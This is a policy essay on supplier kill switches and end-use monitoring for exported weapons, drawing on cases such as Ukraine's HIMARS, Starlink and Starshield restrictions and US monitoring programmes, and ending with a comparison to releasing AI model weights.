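In June 2022 the United States began giving Ukraine HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had altered the hardware and software of the 20 launchers it had sent so that they could not fire long-range missiles, mainly ATACMS, which can fly up to 300 kilometres. The Biden administration feared that Ukraine would use such missiles against targets inside Russia. The launchers could still fire the shorter-range guided rockets that came with them.

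There is no public sign that Ukraine bypassed the alteration to its US-supplied launchers. It began firing ATACMS in October 2023, after Washington agreed to supply some, so either the United States had reversed the alteration or Ukraine used launchers from other countries. The alteration added to an existing control, because Ukraine had no ATACMS until the United States provided them. It would have mattered more if another country had been willing to give Ukraine the missiles.

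In March 2025, Washington suspended arms deliveries to Ukraine and then intelligence sharing, and resumed both on 11 March, after about a week. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) describes the intelligence cut-off as an attempt to force progress in peace talks. Ukraine lost services rather than the use of equipment it already had. These services were American intelligence that it used to choose targets and warn of attacks, and commercial satellite images it received through a US government programme.

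Forbes reported that the United States had also stopped helping to update the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. The jammers kept working, but they would gradually have become less effective as Russian radars changed. European countries had donated the F-16s, so the United States could weaken aircraft it had not itself given to Ukraine.

European allies replaced only some of the intelligence. In the same days, Russian forces retook most of the ground Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. They were already advancing before the pause, so the pause can explain only part of the loss, if any.

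### Starlink and the smuggled terminals

Starlink is a satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukrainian forces use it mainly for communications, but a drone carrying a Starlink terminal can also stay in contact with its pilot far beyond ordinary radio range.

SpaceX controls where Starlink terminals work. Musk has let Ukraine use them throughout its territory, including Russian-occupied regions, but has restricted their use inside Russia, according to Fortune (2026). On 28 July 2026, President Zelensky asked Trump to help lift the restriction so Ukraine could hunt ballistic missile launchers in Russia, according to FDD's *U.S. Should Quickly Heed Ukraine’s Request on Starlink* (2026). Trump did not commit to helping. Ukraine was still asking for permission more than four years into the war, which suggests it had found no good way around the restriction.

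The best-known dispute over coverage dates from 2022. heise's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* repeats the allegation that Musk sabotaged a Ukrainian attack by shutting Starlink down. Musk says the network was already inactive near Crimea and he refused a request to turn it on. In both accounts, a company's owner decided whether Ukraine's drones would reach their target.

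Starlink has also provided the clearest example of a supplier disabling diverted military equipment. Russian units mounted smuggled terminals on drones and used them to attack Ukrainian supply routes around Pokrovsk (Small Wars Journal, 2026). At the start of February 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and a speed limit (Post, 2026, *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*). The network stopped serving unlisted terminals in Ukraine.

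The block worked quickly. A Ukrainian officer told Post that Russian drone pilots now had to pass information by radio, which he could intercept. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, expected Russian forces to struggle to keep up their pace of long-range drone strikes unless they found workarounds, according to Ukrinform's *Russia Scrambles to Restore Connectivity as Starlink Restrictions Disrupt Battlefield C2*. Russian forces began looking for ways around the block almost immediately (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Ukraine exploited this by charging Russian users fake fees. The same officer thought Russia had alternatives to Starlink and only needed time to expand them.

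SpaceX was much slower to act than its technology allowed. *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System* (Lapaiev, 2025) described Russia's growing use of smuggled terminals in April 2025, ten months before the block. Blocking them was presumably difficult partly because Ukrainian and Russian terminals were operating close together along the front. SpaceX needed Ukraine's list to tell them apart.

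### The Starshield speed cap

Eight months later, a speed limit stopped Ukraine's own drones. Ukraine uses Starshield, the military version of Starlink, to fly interceptors into Russian attack drones and to strike targets up to 125 miles behind the front. On the night of 13–14 October 2026, with no warning to the armed forces, terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection when they moved too fast. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the cutoff speed at 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the vehicle and the unit.

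The cap was especially damaging for air defence. Russia's jet-powered drones fly at about 400 kilometres an hour, and Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of them in November, 12 times the August number. Slower Ukrainian strike drones were also easier to shoot down. One unit cancelled missions, and a commander of medium-range strikes said all his operations were on hold.

The overall military effect is less certain. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands an army corps, said the changes had affected operations only briefly and harmed civilians more. Both commanders may be right, since units that relied on fast drones would have suffered most.

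Service returned on 24 October, ten days after the cap began, according to *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* (The Straits Times, 2026). In November Zelensky reported new speed limits along the entire front and in occupied areas. SpaceX called the reports false (Cook, 2026, *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*). By 1 December Ukraine was finding workarounds, though armies were still looking for alternatives because of Musk's limits (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*).

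Public accounts still conflict over who imposed the October cap. Musk said the US government controlled Starshield and that the president ultimately decided any limits. Trump denied ordering them. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two American officials and a Western one said the order had come from inside the White House. At the time, Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries because fuel prices were high before the American midterm elections.

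A technical fault seems unlikely, because Starshield-connected vehicles worked normally when Ukraine tested them elsewhere in Europe. That suggests a limit tied to Ukrainian territory. The three officials' account also fits the timing of the dispute. But a month after the first failures, Zelensky said Ukraine still had no clear explanation. A buyer that does not know who restricted its equipment can hardly appeal the decision or predict the next one.

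### Civilian drones and stolen harvesters

DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market for small civilian drones, began building geographic limits into its products in 2013. Its drones would not take off near major airports and other sensitive sites unless the company unlocked the area for an approved pilot. In 2017 DJI extended the limits to much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping explosives from small drones.

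Many users got round DJI's flight limits with altered software, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies have both flown its drones extensively. In January 2025, after similar changes in Europe, DJI stopped enforcing most of the limits in the United States, where pilots now see a warning they can dismiss. The company argued that operators should bear final responsibility. The limits had probably prevented many careless flights near airports, but they did little to stop armed groups. DJI's decision also shows that an exporter relying on a manufacturer's lock needs a contract that prevents the manufacturer from removing it.

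A remote lock on stolen farm machines worked better, at least at first. In 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer. CNN reported that some were taken more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves found that the combine harvesters had been locked remotely. CNN's source believed the thieves had found people to help them bypass the lock, and said they could also sell the machines for parts. It is not publicly known whether they ever got the harvesters working.

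The harvesters were easier to protect than weapons would be. The dealer knew about the theft immediately, the thieves took weeks to move the machines, nobody was jamming their radio signals, and a harvester that would not start endangered nobody.

### Which controls did users get round?

The cases differ in where the control was located.

| Case | Location of the control | Did users get round it? |
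|---|---|---|
| HIMARS launchers | In the launcher | No public sign of it |
| DJI drones | In the drone | Yes, widely |
| Melitopol harvesters | In the machine, triggered remotely | Unknown |
| Intelligence for Ukraine | In a service | Partly, with European help |
| Smuggled Starlink terminals | In a service | Russian forces tried, but lost capability at first |
| Starshield speed cap | In a service | Partly, after several weeks |

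Controls in a service seem harder to defeat than controls inside equipment, because the user does not have the satellites or intelligence agency that provide the service. A Russian engineer could take apart a smuggled terminal, but the supplier could still deny it a satellite connection. The user therefore usually needs a substitute for the whole service. Six cases are too few to prove this, and a control inside equipment can also work, as the HIMARS alteration apparently did.

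This gives an exporter worried about theft a reason to make a weapon depend on an outside service, but it also gives a buyer worried about the exporter a reason not to buy the weapon. Such dependence is little help with munitions designed to work without any outside connection, because any lock has to be inside the weapon or its control station.

### Could the supplier use the lock in a quarrel?

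One of buyers' three main objections to locks is that a supplier may use them for political pressure, even if both sides originally meant them for stolen weapons. The events of March 2025 and October 2026 make this objection hard to dismiss. The Starshield case is particularly worrying because Ukraine had agreed to a speed limit in February as part of a measure against smuggled terminals. It is not clear whether the October cap used the same technical feature, but the two cases show that a restriction acceptable against a thief can do serious harm when applied to the lawful user.

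A common defence of locks, that the supplier already has this power, is strong for advanced aircraft but weak for loitering munitions. A lock on an advanced aircraft would add little to the leverage the supplier has through parts and updates. Justin Bronk, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, made a similar point about the F-35. If an air force also relies on the United States for targeting, communications and munitions, he wrote, its dependence on American mission data "isn't your main problem". Loitering munitions may need very little from the supplier once delivered, so a lock could give it a power that it would not otherwise have.

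Another reply is to let the lock disable only weapons that the buyer no longer holds. In the hypothetical sale of 1,000 munitions, the contract could let the seller disable only serial numbers that the buyer had reported missing. The design could enforce this by requiring the buyer's digital signature on every shutdown command. Ukraine wanted the February block on smuggled Starlink terminals, which came close to this model because Ukraine's defence ministry helped decide which terminals would work.

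This reply largely meets the objection, but the exporter would lose much of what it wanted. Like a switch held by the buyer alone, it would not help if the buyer deliberately retransferred the equipment or if the buyer's government collapsed.

Jointly held keys could preserve more of the lock's value. The seller, the buyer and a third state could each hold one key, and a shutdown command would need signatures from any two of them.

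- If thieves take munitions from a depot, the buyer and seller can disable them.
- If the buyer's government collapses, the seller and the third state can act.
- If the buyer retransfers the munitions, the seller can act only if it convinces the third state.
- If the seller and buyer quarrel over something else, the seller cannot disable the munitions alone.

The same rule should apply to renewing permissions that expire. The buyer and the third state could then keep the munitions working even if the seller refused to sign.

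This arrangement depends heavily on which state is chosen as the third party. A close ally of the seller may approve whatever the seller asks, leaving the buyer little better off than before, while a friend of the buyer may never agree to a shutdown. None of the known restrictions on Ukraine went through such an arrangement, so there is no record of how one would work under pressure.

Joint keys also do not oblige the seller to provide anything else. Requiring two signatures could have prevented a shutdown command, but it could not have made the United States share intelligence in March 2025. A buyer that fears a quarrel would also need to stock spare parts and obtain the right to update the software. With those protections, joint control largely answers the objection for simple munitions, but much less so for a jet like the F-35.

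### Could an enemy find it?

An enemy that discovered how to trigger a lock could disable many weapons at once. No enemy did this in the cases described here. Russia has reportedly jammed Starlink widely, which is different from taking control of its lock. TWZ has warned that attackers could use the F-35's logistics network to feed in false information or disrupt operations, and several countries have built firewalls around their data.

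The usual reply is that the seller should show the buyer's engineers how the lock works, including its source code, and keep only the keys secret. Cryptographers have long argued that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Disclosure lets more people look for mistakes and reassures the buyer that the lock has no hidden functions. The seller could keep its target recognition software secret by putting the lock on a separate chip.

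Disclosure helps, but the buyer must also verify that the delivered chips match the design it saw. Opening a few munitions might expose an extra radio receiver. A small change inside a chip would be much harder to find, and few buyers have the laboratories to look for one. Disclosure can also help the enemy if the design has a flaw that the buyer's engineers miss.

Joint control also reduces the risk from stolen keys. Suppose each of the three holders has a 2 per cent chance of losing its key to an enemy in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The annual risk that an enemy could disable the munitions would be about 5.9 per cent if any one key were enough, but about 0.12 per cent if any two were needed. The improvement would be much smaller if the three governments used the same equipment to store their keys, because one flaw could expose all of them.

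The objection therefore seems partly answerable. A disclosed lock with a separate key for each weapon and joint control of shutdowns should be considerably safer than a secret lock with a single master key. But having no lock would give an enemy even less to attack, and a buyer facing a state with strong hackers could reasonably prefer that.

### Could it fail in battle?

The third objection is that locks can fail without any hostile act, through bad clocks, lost keys or software errors, and the buyer's soldiers would bear the consequences. The Starshield cap shows that even a brief interruption can matter. One Ukrainian corps reported that its pilot lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time, and Zelensky said that losing the link meant losing the interceptor.

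Suppose the lock in the invented sale blocks one lawful launch in 100. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 20 chance that thieves take 100 munitions, and that the lock would stop them from launching 80 of those. If the buyer goes to war and tries to fire all 1,000 munitions, it should expect the lock to block about ten lawful launches. The lock would prevent an average of four launches by thieves (80 ÷ 20). If it blocked only one lawful launch in 1,000, the buyer should expect to lose one launch instead of ten.

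Whether four prevented attacks are worth ten refused launches depends on what the thieves would have hit. The buyer may also benefit little, because the stolen munitions might have been used in another country. A lock is therefore easier for the exporter and the buyer's neighbours to justify than for the army that has to rely on it.

Sellers can reduce the risk by testing locks thoroughly, issuing permissions that last a long time, and letting a weapon work when a check fails for an innocent reason. But long permissions give a thief more time to use a stolen weapon, and letting weapons work after a failed check makes the lock easier to defeat. Locking only the control stations may be a better compromise, because crews could check 20 stations every morning but might not discover a faulty lock on a sealed munition until they try to launch it.

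A lock that activates only after somebody reports a loss is less likely to fail at the wrong moment, because it does nothing during normal use. It can still disable the wrong weapon if a clerk enters the wrong serial number. Such mistakes would probably happen, since Ukraine's lists of lost and fired weapons contained hundreds of items that were later found on hand. The seller should therefore be able to reverse a shutdown quickly, at least while the buyer still holds the weapon.

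This objection is the hardest to answer completely. Engineers can make lock failures rare, but a buyer would need evidence from realistic trials under jamming, in cold weather and after rough handling. Without that evidence, an army has good reason to refuse a lock on weapons its soldiers depend on to survive.

### What buyers have done

Buyers have mostly responded by reviewing orders and looking for alternatives rather than cancelling. In March 2025 Portugal and Canada said they were reconsidering their options for new fighters. Portugal had made no commitment to the F-35, but Canada had planned to buy nearly 90 and had a contract for the first 16. Canada's defence ministry said it was not cancelling the contract. Trevithick reported in February 2026 that further disputes with Washington had led to another review.

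Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, said Germany might discuss cancelling its F-35s if the United States restricted them as it had Ukraine's F-16s. Threats to leave the programme are not always carried out. Insinna (2019) reports in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* that two partners had threatened to quit years earlier because of problems with the jet, but both stayed.

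Leaving a supplier is difficult because building a replacement takes much longer than the supplier needs to cut off support. Bronk estimated that Britain would need a decade and vast investment to create a credible force without the F-35. To switch from Starlink to OneWeb, the satellite network of the European operator Eutelsat, Ukraine would have to replace thousands of terminals, because Starlink's cannot connect to OneWeb. OneWeb's terminals are also heavier and need too much power for many front-line uses, according to a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *As Ukraine struggles with Starlink and US satellite data* (2026). The European Union's planned constellation, IRIS², is years from operating. Germany is developing its own military satellites, and Ukraine plans to obtain some too.

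Other buyers want more control over what they already use. Israel won the right to install its own F-35 software, and the Netherlands has isolated some of its sensitive data, though reprogramming still happens in the United States. The US Air Force has promised not to repeat its mistake over data rights with its next fighter, the F-47. Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, argues that Britain can develop advanced military technology, including AI, while keeping both its autonomy and its American alliance. That may be realistic for some software, but Britain's failure to get its own F-35 laboratory suggests that even a close ally should settle such rights before committing to buy.

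Buyers of loitering munitions are in a stronger position because they can often find another supplier within months. An exporter that insists on sole control of a lock may therefore lose the order. It would probably do better to offer a disclosed lock that can be activated only if the buyer or a third state agrees, and to guarantee the buyer's right to keep the munitions working if the two governments fall out.

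## Can an exporter tell how an autonomous weapon is being used?

An exporter usually can't tell how an autonomous weapon is being used unless somebody outside the buyer's army reports what happened. The United States inspects exported weapons more than any other seller, but its officials say they did not design the inspections to check how buyers use the weapons. Autonomous weapons make this harder to check because the software may leave no record of why it selected a target, and the buyer can change the software after the sale.

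### Monitoring that does not cover use

GAO's *Northern Triangle* (2022) examined American equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras. US law requires a monitoring programme that gives reasonable assurance, as far as practicable, that recipients use equipment only for its intended purposes. Pentagon officials told GAO that their monitoring programme, Golden Sentry, was meant to check only that recipients still had the equipment and guarded it properly, not how they used it. The officials relied mainly on outsiders' reports to learn of misuse, but had not considered looking into the allegations that GAO found in such reports.

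Between August 2018 and October 2021, Guatemalan officials allegedly misused Jeeps provided by the Pentagon several times. In one case, the Pentagon determined that they had deployed the Jeeps to intimidate US embassy staff. Neither the Pentagon nor the State Department recorded most of the allegations, so they could not look for a pattern. The intimidation was easy for the embassy to notice because its own staff were the targets. An embassy would find it much harder to learn about a strike on a remote village.

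As early as 2000, GAO found that the Pentagon was not effectively carrying out the requirement for its field staff to observe and report on how foreign governments used American equipment.

The Pentagon has fixed some smaller problems since 2022. By June 2026 it had explained how officials should investigate alleged misuse of equipment outside Golden Sentry and told regional commands to review the monitoring data at least quarterly. GAO's central recommendation was that the Pentagon evaluate whether Golden Sentry gives reasonable assurance about use and plan how to correct any deficiencies. That recommendation remains open. In December 2025, three years after the finding, Pentagon officials said they were still working with the State Department on a study.

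### Terms too vague to break

Evidence of how a weapon was used does not help if the contract doesn't say what the buyer may do with it. According to GAO, the State Department found no violation by a buyer whose aircraft contract set no clear limits, then told its embassy to clarify the requirements. If a contract deliberately leaves out terms of use, the broad list of permitted purposes in section 4 of the Arms Export Control Act applies.

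Selling an autonomous munition on general terms would probably lead to the same outcome, since such terms do not distinguish between ways of choosing targets. The exporter could instead forbid the autonomous mode within three kilometres of a town, or allow it only against radars. An official could check a launch record against either of these rules, but not against a promise to use the weapon responsibly.

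### Reports of civilian harm

Aidan Winn, a RAND researcher who previously worked on security cooperation at the Pentagon, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *National Security Memorandum 20 and the Challenge of Operational End-Use Monitoring* (2024) that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department had ever trained or assigned staff to monitor how buyers used American weapons in operations. President Biden issued the memorandum in February 2024. It required arms recipients to give credible written assurances that they would obey humanitarian law. The Trump administration rescinded it a year later.

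*Expanding the Scope of End-Use Monitoring Policies to Address Operational Use* (Winn, Laufer and Danaf, 2025), a RAND study, reviews the existing programmes and proposes ways to add monitoring of operational use, to complement the Pentagon's efforts to reduce civilian harm in its own operations. In the 2024 article, Winn had suggested using the staff whom American regional commands were assigning to assess such harm. Winn also recommended learning from non-governmental groups, which have local contacts and experience with forensic evidence, and had compiled most of the reports implicating American weapons in Gaza.

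In 2023, the State Department set up the Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance, a process for handling reports of civilian harm. Officials first analysed the incident, including whether an American weapon was involved. They then assessed what it meant for policy and whether the buyer might have broken the terms of the sale, and finally decided how to respond. This was the closest the United States had come to routinely checking how buyers used its weapons.

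GAO's *Human Rights* (2025) found that the department received 617 reports between August 2023 and December 2024 but had not finished investigating any that it considered credible. Officials said they needed more resources. The department accepted reports only from within the US government, although the United Nations and other outside bodies had identified thousands of incidents in the Israel-Hamas war alone. GAO recommended giving outsiders a way to submit allegations, such as an online form, but the department called this impractical.

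In December 2025 the department said it no longer used the process, which no statute required and which it did not expect to have the resources to run properly. The following month it said it still tracked incidents of civilian harm to inform its reviews of arms transfers. The information may still affect future sales, but the department has dropped its set procedure for finding out what happened in a particular strike.

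### What evidence does a strike leave?

Someone investigating an autonomous strike needs to know which weapon hit the target, who launched it, whether a person or the software chose the target, and what the software classified the target as. Most ordinary evidence helps answer the first two questions but is of little use for the last two.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
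|---|---|---|
| Debris | The type of munition and, with a legible serial number, the original buyer | Which mode the crew selected |
| Bystanders' video | The time, place and final approach | Who or what decided on the dive |
| Video from the weapon | What the camera saw and, if recorded, the moment a crew member approved the attack | Everything, if the munition sent no video |
| Satellite images | Damage, and sometimes military vehicles nearby | Vehicles that came and went between two images |
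| Witnesses | Whether soldiers were present; from a crew member, what the orders were | What the software detected |
| Control station log | Launch time, mode, permitted targets, search area and software version | Why the munition chose one object over another |
| Onboard log | The image and score that led to the attack | Everything, if the explosion destroyed it |

Video from piloted drones has been especially useful for showing how they were used. A UN commission of inquiry used footage that Russian drone units had posted online, along with other evidence, to establish that operators had pursued individual civilians in Ukraine's Kherson province. A munition that attacks without a radio link sends back no video. Its memory chip sits close to the warhead, so the best onboard records will usually come from munitions that failed to explode and therefore did the least harm.

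The control station log is more promising because the station survives the attack. In the invented sale, a crew launches six munitions to find tanks near a market town, and one hits a delivery truck and kills five civilians. The crew may have picked out the truck and approved the attack, the software may have mistaken the truck for a tank, or the crew may have drawn the search area over the market without checking whether it was open.

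Debris and craters would look the same in all three cases. An accurate station log would show whether the crew had used the autonomous mode, which would rule the first explanation in or out. It would also show the search area, which an investigator could lay over a satellite image of the town. The investigator would still need witnesses, written orders or radio intercepts to establish whether the crew knew about the market.

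The legal answers would differ too. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime. A software error might be an accident that the crew could not reasonably have foreseen, or a failure to take precautions, particularly if the crew had been warned that the recogniser often confused trucks with tanks. So an investigator who can prove only that the buyer's munition hit a truck can't tell whether the buyer broke the law, or even whether it broke a contract that permits any defensive use.

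The exporter could also try to reconstruct the software's choice. If the log identifies the exact version, engineers can run a copy on overhead pictures of similar trucks. Repeated mistakes would make the second explanation more likely but would not prove it, because dust, an odd camera angle or a nearby object may have affected how the software classified the truck during the strike.

### When the buyer retrains the recogniser

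Even if the exporter's officials reviewed the munition carefully before the sale, the buyer can change it afterwards. In the invented sale, the seller trains the recogniser to find tanks and radars and tests it before delivery. A year later, the enemy starts moving ammunition by truck. The buyer's engineers add several thousand pictures of military trucks, retrain the recogniser and load the new version onto every munition. They have a sound military reason for the change and may not have broken any promise, unless the contract forbids such changes.

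The new version finds 90 per cent of military trucks, but it also mistakes 8 per cent of civilian trucks for military ones. The seller's version mistook only 1 per cent of civilian trucks for a permitted target. (These rates are invented.) On a road that carries 10 military and 200 civilian trucks a day, the new version would mark nine military trucks and 16 civilian ones, so 64 per cent of the trucks it marked would be civilian. A careful crew could reject those 16, but in autonomous mode a munition might attack the first truck it marked.

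Counting serial numbers would not reveal the change, but the exporter could learn about it in three ways, each with a different weakness.

- **Version records.** Each control station notes when a new version arrived, who installed it and its digital fingerprint. This tells the exporter that something changed, provided that the buyer keeps the record honestly.
- **Attestation reports.** The munition's hardware signs a report of the software it is running, which can expose a version missing from the record. The report shows that the software is different, but not whether it is more dangerous.
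- **A duty to re-test.** The buyer must test the recogniser again after a change and share the results. This measures the effect of the change, if the buyer tests the version it actually uses.

A small re-test can catch a change this big. If the testers show the recogniser 100 new pictures of civilian trucks, the original version will make about one mistake and the retrained version about eight. If they treat four or more mistakes as a warning, they will catch the retrained version about 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flag the original about 2 per cent of the time. Getting suitable pictures is harder. They must show the trucks, roads and weather of the actual war, and the buyer must not have used them in training, or the recogniser will seem more accurate than it is.

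Testing and attestation also depend on each other. A buyer could submit a cautious version for the test and fly a more aggressive one. To prevent this, the exporter needs the fingerprint of the tested version, an attestation report from munitions in the depot, and the right to check again later.

A draft from the UN talks includes a similar duty. In December 2025 the GGE on LAWS proposed that states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft leaves this review to states in general and gives the original seller no particular role. It also doesn't define a significant impact, so an army that added only one class of vehicle to the target list might sincerely call the change a routine update. A sale contract could avoid disputes over what counts by requiring a new test whenever the buyer changes the list of target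 classes or retrains the recogniser.

None of these measures would catch a buyer that changed the weapon by connecting it to something else. The UN group's final report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that in a network of sensors and weapons, one part may find a target, another check it and a third attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, which suggested a more fixed design. The chair said the new wording meant the same, but the article questions this.

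The weapon an exporter sold may be only part of the system that chooses targets. If the buyer's own radar network began sending targets to the munitions, the munitions' software might stay exactly as delivered and pass every attestation check. The exporter would have to ask about the network as well, and most buyers would be even less willing to let a foreign government inspect it.

### What the law expects of the exporter

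The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share a first article, known as common Article 1, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect for" the conventions in all circumstances. Nearly everyone accepts that a state must control its own forces, but there is dispute over how far it must also influence others.

The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the article to mean that a state must not help others violate the conventions and must do what it reasonably can to prevent and stop violations. On this reading, a state should refuse to supply weapons if the facts, or the buyer's past behaviour, lead it to expect that the buyer will use them unlawfully. The United States does not accept that the article obliges it to secure other countries' compliance, though it says it often tries to do so as a matter of policy.

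The International Court of Justice has supported parts of the broader reading. In 1986 it held that the United States must not encourage the Contra rebels in Nicaragua to violate humanitarian law. In April 2024 it declined to order Germany to stop supplying arms to Israel, but it reminded all states of their obligation to avoid the risk that arms they supply to a party to a conflict might be used in violations. Neither decision set out a duty to inspect how a buyer uses weapons after delivery.

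Even on the broad reading, much depends on what the exporter knows or should expect. A government that has read launch logs showing that a buyer repeatedly released munitions over crowded markets can hardly claim ignorance when it ships more. It could make that claim more easily if it had never asked for the logs. The law may therefore give a nervous exporter a reason not to look, unless the exporter's own legislation requires it to. The Arms Trade Treaty creates a similar problem, because its ban on some transfers depends on what the exporter knows when it authorises them.

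Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review whether using any new weapon they develop or acquire would be unlawful. EJIL: Talk! warns that the UN group's wide definition could extend this review to sensors and other equipment merely because they might contribute to an autonomous attack, and that it is unclear whether states intended this. An exporter could ask to see a summary of the buyer's review before delivery, but would first have to check that the buyer has joined the protocol. Many states have not, including all of the five main drone sellers except China.

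### What the UN talks say about sales

The December 2025 draft would have states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law. The exception is the minimum quantity needed for training or for developing countermeasures.

The draft's test would block few sales because it applies only to the weapon. A munition that finds tanks can be used lawfully in an empty desert, even if the buyer plans to use it in a city. An exporter worried about misuse has to judge the buyer as well. The draft also contains no duty to monitor a weapon after its transfer.

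Some of the draft's other provisions would be more useful to an exporter that copied them into a contract. Under the draft, states should make sure that the weapons can be deactivated by people in good time, or can destroy or disable themselves. They should limit the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission without human intervention. They must have effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. A seller could reasonably ask to be told the results, although the draft does not give it that right.

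The wording may have changed since, as UNODA lists three later drafts before the final report. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress in the talks, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

In November, a UN conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing itself to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference decides by consensus, so any one state could block them. Drafting can now begin, but a government that exports autonomous munitions before 2028 will almost certainly have to write its own conditions on use.

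### The buyer's case against sharing logs

The most useful evidence of how the weapon was used is also what a buyer would least like to hand over, even if it has no misuse to hide. A year of launch logs would reveal where the buyer's units operate, which vehicles they target, how often they rely on the autonomous mode and how fast they use up munitions. The exporter might pass this information to a rival, use it in a political dispute or lose it to hackers. Target patterns are sensitive too, since an enemy that knew them could disguise its vehicles.

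Delaying the exporter's access to the logs would remove some of the danger. After six months, most of the locations in them would be out of date. But the target patterns might still be in use, and the exporter might have delivered another thousand munitions by then.

The contract could also limit what the exporter sees. The buyer might release only the records for a particular place and day, and only after a credible report of harm. A neutral examiner could read them and answer an agreed question, such as whether the crew used the autonomous mode within three kilometres of a town, without passing on anything else. Both sides would have to trust the examiner, and the exporter would still depend on journalists, residents and aid groups to learn of the strike.

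If the buyer keeps the logs until somebody asks, it may be tempted to edit them. A sealed record, which cryptographers call a commitment, can prevent this without disclosing the contents:

1. At the end of each day, the control station adds a long random number to its log and computes a digital fingerprint of the two together.
2. It sends the fingerprint to the exporter and keeps the log and the random number.
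3. When somebody reports a strike, the exporter asks for that day's log and random number.
4. The exporter computes the fingerprint again. If it matches the one received earlier, the buyer has not changed the log since that day.

The exporter can't reconstruct the log from its fingerprint. If the station sends a fingerprint every day, including days without a launch, the exporter can't count the attacks either. An army that has lost its connection could send the missing fingerprints later, though it would have had longer to alter those logs.

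The seal protects only what the station recorded. A crew could launch from a station that the exporter does not know about, or tamper with the log before the end of the day. Automatic recording and a separate fingerprint for each hour would make tampering harder, but somebody with full control of the station may still be able to do it. The buyer can also refuse to open the log. The exporter would then have no proof of misuse, but it could withhold further munitions in response to the refusal if the contract allowed it.

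Sealed logs can also help the buyer answer false accusations. If an enemy claims that it attacked a market, the buyer can unseal that day's record, which it could not have altered after the accusation. This may appeal to an army that expects to be investigated anyway, particularly one that needs foreign parliaments to approve its next shipment. A buyer will probably refuse if it has little to fear from foreign opinion and can turn to another supplier that doesn't require logs.

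## How far does the comparison with releasing AI model weights hold?

Model weights are the learned numbers in a trained AI model. A developer that publishes them loses control of the model much as an exporter loses control of a munition on delivery, and neither can recall what it has released. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because an inspector can count munitions and each one explodes only once, while anyone who has the weights can copy them for almost nothing and use them indefinitely. A model that stays on its developer's servers is more like an F-35, whose owner continues to depend on the supplier.

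### From delivery to use

| | Exported munition | Published weights | Model on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A named end user | Anyone who downloads the file | Account holders, whose identity the developer may not know |
| Identification | A serial number on each item | None, because all copies are identical | Not needed, because no copy leaves |
| Promise | An end-use certificate, normally from a government | Licence terms | Terms of service |
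| Checks | Visits to the depot | None | Records of what users ask and what the model answers |
| Continuing needs | Few | Computing power, from any supplier | The developer's servers |

Export controls normally start with a known buyer. An article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, describes the American rules as designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. An arms exporter can sell to one government and refuse its neighbour, but a developer that publishes model weights makes them available to everyone, including people it would have refused as customers.

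Nobody can take an inventory of published weights either. A developer that gives weights privately to ten companies could trace a leak by making different tiny, harmless changes to each copy. That does not work for a public download, because the developer does not know who took which copy. An inspector who found the file on an army's computer couldn't rule out that the army had other copies. CNAS (2024) pointed out that the developer of an open model cannot monitor harmful use, because the model runs on other people's hardware.

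Computing power is the closest equivalent to spare parts, because model weights can't run without it. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. At one byte per number, that is 2,800 gigabytes, so just loading the model would take 20 AI chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, or ten if every number were compressed to half a byte. A government that restricts chip exports can therefore limit how many people run such a model and how heavily they use it.

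Suppliers of computing power have less leverage than suppliers of aircraft parts. Only a few companies can make an F-35 part, but many can rent out computing power, and the same chips run any model. Suppliers also have no leverage over small models. The target recognition software in a loitering munition has to run on a small onboard computer, so anyone who obtains the software can probably run it on a laptop.

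### Copies that never run out

A militia that steals 100 munitions can carry out at most 100 attacks with them. If it steals a model's weights, it can run as many copies as its computers allow and share the file with its allies without losing it. Each munition recovered reduces the militia's supply, but recovering the file achieves nothing if the militia has made another copy. An exporter can therefore reasonably tolerate a small rate of loss from a depot, while a developer that wants to keep weights private can't tolerate even one theft.

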